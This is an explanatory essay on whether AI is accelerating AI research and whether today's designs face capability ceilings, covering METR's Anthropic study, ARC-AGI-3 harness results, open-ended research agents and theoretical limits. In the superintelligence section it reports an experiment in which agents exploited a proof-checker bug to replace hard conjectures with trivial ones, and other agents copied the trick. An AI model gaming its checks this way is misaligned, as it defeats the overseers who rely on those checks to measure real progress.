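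METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index is the one outsiders can examine best. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of these, which finished training between July and October.

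The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times makes the result look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

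METR also lists reasons why its estimate of the acceleration may be wrong. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later improvement, and the index consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated the growth of models' real-world effects.

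METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from expanding its training compute faster than before. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this is a subjective estimate, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

Readers can't judge the 80% figure because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that these made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was behind the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely almost entirely on METR's judgement on the most important point.

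A study like this can establish that a company's unreleased models continue the trend of its public ones, which no outsider could otherwise know. It is much worse at establishing the cause, because METR could not observe how Anthropic would have progressed through 2026 if its researchers had worked without AI, and had to infer it.

The team also looked for bottlenecks and saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing or data would halt progress within 12 months. They have little confidence in this, because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they received more detailed information.

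### A delayed effect of reasoning training?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. The rough doubling of the public index's growth in 2024 came entirely from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models that year. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024.

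Epoch AI has found evidence that better methods can speed up progress. Progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined, and a separate, steeper line for reasoning models best described all three. These models' scores jumped once and then grew two to three times as fast as those of other models.

This explanation is consistent with everything in the public record. It fits less well with METR's view that AI's share of the credit had grown over time and reached 80% by October, but most of the evidence for that view is redacted.

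*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways. One version fits the points quite well with a sudden jump when Anthropic moved to the larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The larger model size would explain the jump without any help from AI doing AI research, but the faster growth afterwards would still need an explanation.

If reasoning training caused the acceleration, Anthropic's pace in 2027 should stay at its new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If the cause is instead AI's contribution to research, and that contribution keeps growing, the pace should rise again.

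### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves much more than twofold, argues Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study. This is because better methods are only one part of effective compute, and labour is only one part of what it takes to find better methods.

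By Genewein's figures, effective compute has been growing by about 3.5 doublings a year, with 1.9 coming from chips and spending and 1.6 from better methods. To reach 7 doublings a year without faster growth in computing, better methods would have to supply 5.1, or 3.2 times as many as before. Cotra (2026) uses a slightly lower factor of 2 to 3 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

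She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so labour has to speed up by the square of that factor. The table applies the same steps to METR's whole range, on the assumption that AI caused all the acceleration.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of finding better methods | Speed-up in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
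| 3 times | 5.4 times | 29 times |

Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to double the pace of progress, and she raises this to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She describes this as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. A team ten times as large would achieve less, because people on large teams get in each other's way.

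The steps are reasonable, but the squaring magnifies any error. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes a range of about 3 to 29, so the result could describe either a company whose staff have very good tools or one that AI has transformed.

If AI deserves 80% of the credit for a doubling, it has made the search for better methods about 2.2 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The loop formula then puts r × f at about 0.55. The low end of METR's range gives about 0.3. Both values are above the 0.1 to 0.2 implied by Naam's estimate. At 0.55, the loop would need to be only about twice as strong to sustain itself.

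These figures are probably too high. The formula describes a steady pace, but a company that has just started to rely on good agents may get a one-time boost. Anthropic's agents also improved partly because the company bought more chips, and the formula counts that improvement as an effect of the loop. METR's result therefore suggests that the loop is stronger than Naam calculated, but does not show that it is close to sustaining itself.

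Cotra also says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes each gain in AI will keep producing another at least as large, and one doubling of the pace isn't enough to show this.

### What researchers report about themselves

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate agrees well with Anthropic's informal Slack polls of its staff. In October, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median answer in February, for Opus 4.6, was a factor of two.

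The trend is striking, but people are bad at estimating how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20%. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the programmers' mistake is still a good reason not to take Slack polls answered with emoji at face value, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its review of the company's February risk report, partly because the sample was so small.

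Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI tools made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group, possibly because they remembered the experiment.

An experiment could settle the matter but has become hard to run. METR (2026) tried to repeat its study with newer tools and judged the data unreliable. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the study probably missed the people who benefit most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure time properly when someone ran several agents at once. It thought programmers were probably getting more help from AI than a year earlier but couldn't say how much.

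Thomas Kwa of METR instead estimated productivity from output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day to the company's software as before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. A reader replied that easier coding lets a team test more ideas but doesn't make good ideas more common. If so, the extra code would add much less than its quantity suggests.

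### Work that agents can do alone

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. Naam notes that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously.

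The company's other public statements have been cautious. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Brinsa. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

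The share of tasks that agents do is a poor measure of how much they speed up research. If agents do the quarter of the work that is easiest to delegate, the remaining three-quarters may still determine when the next model is ready. An agent can also greatly speed up a project without leading any of it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas.

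OpenAI's records show that it would be hard to remove people from AI research altogether. According to Naam, its agents succeeded without human help on only 86% of the research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, over the first seven months of 2026. He argues that fully automated research would require an agent to complete many such tasks in sequence over weeks or months.

OpenAI later reported, in November, that its agents had a 35% success rate in October on tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that gets each quarter of an hour right 86% of the time would get through four hours without a mistake only 9% of the time, and eight hours less than 1% of the time. OpenAI's agents must therefore be noticing and repairing many of their own mistakes, and for long projects that skill matters more than perfect reliability on short tasks.

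In the NanoGPT test, people and agents work on the same problem and their results are timed, so the remaining gap between them can be estimated in dollars. METR estimates that even the best of the six models was better value than a person only on budgets up to about $3,300, which would pay people for little more than a single 1% gain in speed.

This is better evidence than any survey of what agents can do alone, but it leaves out most of what they do at Anthropic, where they work with people who choose the problems and discard the bad ideas. The best models tested were also older than those behind METR's later finding. And a laboratory may have thousands of jobs that a person could do for less than $3,300, so agents could still save its researchers a great deal of time even if they do worse than people on every large project.

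## Are there abilities that today's designs cannot reach?

AI agents may do badly on large research projects simply because they aren't good enough yet, in which case more computing and better training should help. But some researchers argue that language models have limits that no amount of spending will remove, and that machines with the full range of human abilities will need a different design. If so, language models could keep improving on many tests for years without getting any closer to certain abilities.

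### Text, vision and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs, argues that a system can act sensibly only if it can predict the results of its actions. Language models learn to predict words, which he considers much easier than predicting what a camera or a robot's sensors will record next. In his view, a model can therefore become excellent at coding and mathematics and still know little about how the physical world behaves.

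In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that no robot could do what a ten-year-old can do without training, The Korea Times reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He added that no car could drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

LeCun supports his case with a calculation reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news article published by IT之家 on 30 November. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that makes 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, or about 115 terabytes in that time. A small child has therefore taken in at least as much raw data as the largest models, and LeCun concludes that training on text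 alone can never produce human-level AI.

But raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Each moment of vision is almost identical to the one before, while text is full of things people have already worked out. Children born blind receive none of those 115 terabytes, yet they grow up with normal intelligence. Many frontier models also train on images as well as text, and in reinforcement learning they learn from the results of their own actions, at least inside software.

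The robots and cars are better evidence of a gap, but they show only what machines can't do now. A robot may fail because its hands are clumsy, or because nobody has recorded enough physical work for it to learn from, even if the design of its model is sound.

AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to build what LeCun calls world models, which learn from video and other sensor data. They are designed to predict a summary of what will happen next and ignore details that nobody could predict. A driver needs to foresee that a van will pull out, but not how the leaves behind it will move. LeCun has sometimes been less firm in rejecting language models. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that in June he said building better ones could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". Three weeks later he again said they would not lead to real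 intelligence, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

### Software wrapped around the model

Gary Marcus worries mainly about reliability. A neural network produces what is plausible, which is usually but not always true. In May 2026 Marcus wrote that some problems, including invented facts and inaccurate reasoning about the world, "may simply not be amenable to current approaches". As an example of an ordinary human task, he gave watching a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discussing the plot sensibly.

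Marcus also says that companies have stopped relying on networks alone. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he said in an interview published on 7 November 2026 that they had been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023 and didn't want to admit it, partly out of pride and partly because a simple story attracts investors. Programmers call this surrounding software a harness. It carries out the model's requests, controls permissions and selects the information the model receives. Marcus counts a model in a harness as neurosymbolic AI, the hybrid approach he has long recommended.

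On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of code from its programming assistant, Claude Code. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. But the leaked code didn't include the model, so the percentage doesn't measure how much of the assistant's ability comes from the rules in that code and how much from the model.

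### Learning from little, and learning that lasts

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main weakness of today's models is generalisation, the ability to apply what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him as saying in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is fundamental. He didn't expect more scaling to fix it and said the field had to return to research.

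Mitchell cites researchers at Apple who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. One problem asked how many kiwis somebody had picked and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, a detail most people would ignore. All the models did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals.

Sutskever disagrees with LeCun about text. In 2023 he argued that to predict text accurately, a network has to learn about the world, including people's hopes and motives.

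Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AI agents lacked continual learning. A new employee learns from corrections and is much more useful after six months, but the numbers that make up a language model normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but it starts the next conversation from the same point unless software has saved notes for it. Karpathy expected this and other weaknesses to take about a decade to fix.

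### Puzzles designed to expose a ceiling

ARC-AGI is a good test of these arguments, because François Chollet designed it in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In versions 1 and 2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 squares on a side. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Version 2, from March 2025, often requires several rules in sequence. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need about five minutes for a version 2 puzzle, ten times as long as for version 1.

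Version 1 exposed a limit of pretraining. Developers pretrained ever larger models for years, yet models without an extra reasoning step still did badly on it in March 2026. OpenAI's o1 and o3 did much better because they reasoned before answering. The sceptics were therefore right that pretraining alone was not enough, but developers got past that limit by adding to the existing design.

Version 2 also looked hard at first. In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams submitted more than 15,000 entries, and the winner scored 24% under tight limits on computing power, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Frontier models then improved quickly, though the ARC Prize Foundation suspects that their training included many similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not include it.

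For version 3, launched in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The aim was still "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it. The player gets at most seven controls and no instructions, so it has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

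ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only those that at least two of the ten finished. But OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of the game's score. The best score at launch was 0.5%. A model would get that score if it matched the human baseline on the first level of about one game in thirteen and finished no other levels.

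| Date | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

### One model, two scores

The last two rows of the table describe the same model with different memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the Standard harness a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which summarises the history when it gets too long.

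*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) shows that a model's score can depend heavily on what the test setup lets it remember. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for about 40 grids, although some levels take people about 50 actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

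Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than Astra scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The article also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in a few months.

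ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes that a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games that way. But the human testers could remember their own thoughts between moves, so the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people.

The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses. In its early tests, a harness that researchers had built for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Retained reasoning and compaction are different because they contain no strategies for these games and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products.

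### What Astra's result means for the four arguments

Astra's notes count against the broadest form of LeCun's argument. Astra recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should follow, in a compact notation it had invented. In a separate test with programming tools, it wrote code to check its predictions against what happened. A system based on a language model can therefore predict the consequences of its actions in an unfamiliar world, at least a small and simple one. LeCun's stronger point concerns messy physical data, which the games don't test. The designers made them turn-based so that the difficulty would lie in reasoning rather than perception.

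The result is awkward for Marcus because ARC Prize gave the model no tools in the Standard harness (though a company could run tools behind its own interface). The score rose 55 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra with the same harness. Astra's notation is symbolic, which fits Marcus's belief that intelligence needs symbols, but Astra learned that skill in training rather than from programmed rules.

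With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here, and Sutskever's view of generalisation would have suggested the same. However, the test measures only what happens after the first move of a new game, not how much training a model needed beforehand. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games.

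In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. ARC Prize considers the result real progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, meaning a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real-world problems.

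### Research questions without a scoring program

Agents did much worse on an open-ended test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model is used to. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

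The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this in advance, nine expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the researchers' own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up too early. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then argued that no good detector could exist, which one researcher called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

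AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but never started again with a better idea. They also forgot instructions as the days went on. Both papers were longer than the conference allows.

The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same failures, so a faulty harness is a less likely explanation. The new agent managed its budget differently but no better, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

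Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders, including Kapoor and Narayanan, were already known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, and they disclose this as a possible bias. None of this seems enough to explain reviews this bad. A larger problem is that the tested models are now out of date. The results are from the summer of 2026, before Astra, and the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models.

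Most other tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve. In one such experiment, which Karpathy published in 2026, an agent repeatedly changes a small model's training code and a program scores each version. Judging whether a question has been answered well is a different skill, and no simple program can score it. If AI reviewers could judge this reliably, developers could use their verdicts in reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues found the reviewers' criticisms somewhat encouraging, but because both papers were bad, the researchers couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

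### Learning from one attempt to the next

An AI that plays one game for hours faces an easier memory problem than an employee who stays in a job for years. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that models can carry lessons from one level to the next when the harness preserves their reasoning. Learning across separate attempts seems harder. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game and could keep notes on what they had learned. After 30 games, none had improved.

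This supports Karpathy's complaint about the models of that time. The notes gave the models a memory, but the models either recorded the wrong lessons or failed to apply the right ones. Compaction has a similar weakness, because a summary can leave out something that becomes important later. Kirgis and colleagues think this is partly why their agents drifted away from their instructions.

Developers could also let a model keep learning after its release. In a technique called test-time training, a program adjusts the model's numbers before it answers, using the examples supplied with the problem. A system that used this technique scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles in the 2024 competition, and the winners of the 2025 competition used it too. Each adjustment is made for a single puzzle or set of puzzles. An AI employee would need to accumulate thousands of adjustments over months without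 losing older skills, which is a much harder problem. But the technique shows that a network's numbers don't have to stay fixed after training.

### What would count as a new design?

Whether LeCun and Marcus seem right depends on what counts as "today's designs". There is good evidence of a ceiling on the abilities of a network trained only to predict text, but no leading company relies on such a network alone. The evidence for a ceiling is much weaker for whole systems built around a language model, including their memory, tools and training by trial and error.

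The boundary between a model and the components added to it also moves, so something that looks separate one year may be part of the model the next. The ARC Prize Foundation recalls that step-by-step reasoning began as something outside researchers added to an existing model. OpenAI later developed its own version and trained it into o1.

A small experiment by Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, supports combining neural networks with rule search. Their program contains no neural network and searches for short rules that explain a puzzle. It scored 13.3% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 for far less than a cent each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 competition with 24%, it scored 31.5% on the competition's leaderboard. The result suggests that the two kinds of program fail on different puzzles,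 though frontier models may gain little from the same addition.

It seems reasonable to call a design new if it changes what the system learns from or how it learns. A world model trained mainly on video would qualify, as would a model that updates itself permanently as it works. A better note-taking program would not, even if it raised scores a lot. By this standard, LeCun could be right that human-level AI needs a new design even if the new system still contains a language model.

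### Missing abilities and impossible ones

Even a long list of failures shows only which abilities are missing today. To show that a design can never reach an ability, researchers have to explain why the design itself makes failure unavoidable.

LeCun's examples of robots and cars don't show that any ability is beyond today's designs, and neither does the rejection of two research papers. Sutskever's remark about generalisation describes a serious weakness, but he infers it from how models behave and hasn't shown that it must persist. Karpathy expects the weaknesses he lists to be fixed. Marcus says some problems "may" resist current approaches, which is a reasonable suspicion.

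Other arguments start from the design but reach narrower conclusions. A model whose numbers never change can't absorb a year of new experience, because it can use only its training and whatever fits in its context window. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* lists this among the limitations behind LeCun's case. However, software can store the experience elsewhere and retrieve the relevant parts, and developers can update the numbers.

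A system that chooses words by their probability can't guarantee that every answer is true. People can't guarantee this either, and employers only need a low enough error rate. Agents inside OpenAI were still improving only slowly at doing short tasks reliably in 2026, so unreliability may remain a practical obstacle for years, though not necessarily a permanent one.

LeCun's claim about text also has the right form. If some knowledge of the physical world never appears in text, a model can't learn it from any amount of text. But he hasn't shown that human-level intelligence in general requires such knowledge, or that a language model can't gain it from images, video and practice.

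Repeated failure could eventually show that a ceiling is likely, even without a proof. Models that relied on pretraining alone still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 after several generations, each with far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models and more papers. If those agents fail in the same ways while scores keep rising on tasks that a program can check, that will be much stronger evidence of a ceiling on open-ended work than two rejected papers are.

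## How far above today's systems could a ceiling lie?

Logic, physics and the tasks themselves would still limit what AI could do even if developers fixed the weaknesses in memory and judgement and never ran short of chips, electricity, data or money. Researchers know some of these limits exactly, but even those are hard to turn into a prediction about any real machine.

### A perfect score that nobody can compute

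Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which could be a program or a person. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate.

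There are infinitely many of these environments, so the formula gives simpler ones more weight. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a very low score. It gets a high V at chess but can do nothing in the other environments. A crude program that repeats actions that have tended to bring rewards would score higher, because it would do a little better than chance in almost every environment.

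Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because intelligent people favour simple explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. The disagreement matters because different weights could rank the same agents differently.

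Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every environment that a computer could simulate as one it might be in, and assigns simpler environments higher probabilities. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, considers every way the future could unfold, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

No agent beats AIXI on average across all the environments, but a lucky one can beat it in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. A player who says yes gets the note, so by the 13th any intelligent player will say yes. The man then shoots anyone who does, while an unintelligent player who happens to say no survives.

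No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that a program can only approach the true score in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. Programs that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

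AIXI therefore shows that intelligence, on this definition, has a maximum and that real machines fall short of it, but not by how much. Nobody can calculate the exact score of AIXI, a person or GPT-6 Astra, so people might be at 5% of the maximum or at 95%. The measure also averages over every world a computer could simulate, and most of those have nothing to do with ours.

### Why many copies could outdo many people

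*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses their measure loosely to support the idea that intelligence has no natural stopping point at human level. Genewein and colleagues would call a system superintelligent only if it could reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and finish in about a tenth of the time. That means doing at least 100,000 years of expert work in about a year.

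They think this is possible mainly because AI is software. A model can read several books in seconds, and a faster computer makes it think faster. A company can copy a trained model with everything it remembers, start thousands of copies when it needs them and stop them afterwards. Copies can also directly pool what they learn, whereas people have to explain things to each other in words.

These advantages grow with computing power, so a group of AIs could in principle surpass a large organisation even if no single AI were much smarter than a person. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which now takes about 18 times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after about 15 months. Genewein and colleagues concede that part of this growth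 comes from higher spending. If spending stayed flat and effective compute grew 4.5-fold a year, this would take almost two years.

A large group of AIs may not work well together, which is the weak point in this argument. Human groups benefit from having members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much near-identical models can gain from working as a group. If an agent abandons good ideas too early, a thousand copies of it may all make the same mistake.

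They describe groups of AIs as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with continued scaling, a fundamentally new method, and AI that speeds up AI research. Developers can pursue all four at once, and progress on one can help the others.

Their list of seven obstacles begins with familiar ones. Data may run out, money and natural resources may not keep up, neural networks may prove insufficient, and research may get harder once the easy discoveries have been made. Governments or companies might deliberately slow AI down after accidents or a public backlash.

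The "abstraction barrier" is less familiar. Today's models learn mostly from ideas that people have already put into words. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. This is a guess about an experiment nobody has done. It also leaves open whether a model would do better if it could make its own observations, as people did.

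Developers also need a way to score work that is too advanced for people to judge. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems got hard, an agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating and staged a boycott, but had no way to stop the others from cheating. Training against a faulty checker would make agents better at exploiting its bugs rather than better at mathematics.

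Genewein and colleagues don't estimate how capable AI could become, and they treat the importance of each obstacle as an open research question. They make a stronger case that AI is unlikely to stop at human level than for how far beyond it AI will get.

### Energy per operation

Erasing one bit of information takes at least k × T × ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. This physical minimum is called the Landauer limit. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, it is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

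Chips will run into engineering limits long before that. Nearly all of them use a transistor technology called CMOS. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the limit of its energy efficiency in two ways, one based on the energy lost in the wires and the other on all the main ways an ideally efficient processor uses energy. Their combined estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule using 4-bit numbers, about 200 times as efficient as the chips of the time.

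The table converts these figures into energy per operation and adds the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would probably be enough to match what the brain does, with a range of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

| | Joules per operation |
|---|---|
| Landauer limit, for erasing one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
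| Estimated limit for CMOS chips | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Chips in 2023 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Human brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Human brain, full range | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹² |

If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the brain and a 2023 chip are about equally efficient. But his range is wide enough that the brain could be anywhere from about 50 times less efficient than the chip to about 200 times more. The comparison is also loose because he estimated how much computing a machine would need to do the brain's work, not how many operations the brain performs, and he wasn't counting 4-bit operations.

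A 200-fold gain is less than it sounds, because with the same electricity it would be enough for only slightly more than one numbered GPT generation. It would take about 23 years at the pace researchers expected for 2024 to 2030, which was a fourfold gain in six years. Ho and colleagues aimed only for an estimate within a factor of ten, so the room for improvement could be anywhere from 20-fold to 2,000-fold.

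But AI could have far more computing power than a person without more efficient chips. If a 1-gigawatt data centre used all its electricity to run 2023 chips at full efficiency, it could match the computing power of about 24 million brains on Carlsmith's central figure, and about 240,000 at the cautious end of his range. Nobody knows how to write software that would turn this computing power into the intelligence of even one person. Still, energy gives no reason to expect AI to stop at the level of a single brain.

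### Draughts, weather and chess

Draughts, like noughts and crosses, leaves no room for improvement. In 2007, researchers at the University of Alberta proved that the game on the standard 64-square board ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, and their program can't lose.

Weather forecasts can still improve, but meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow until they swamp the forecast. Better models and instruments can bring forecasters closer to that limit, but greater intelligence can't supply missing measurements.

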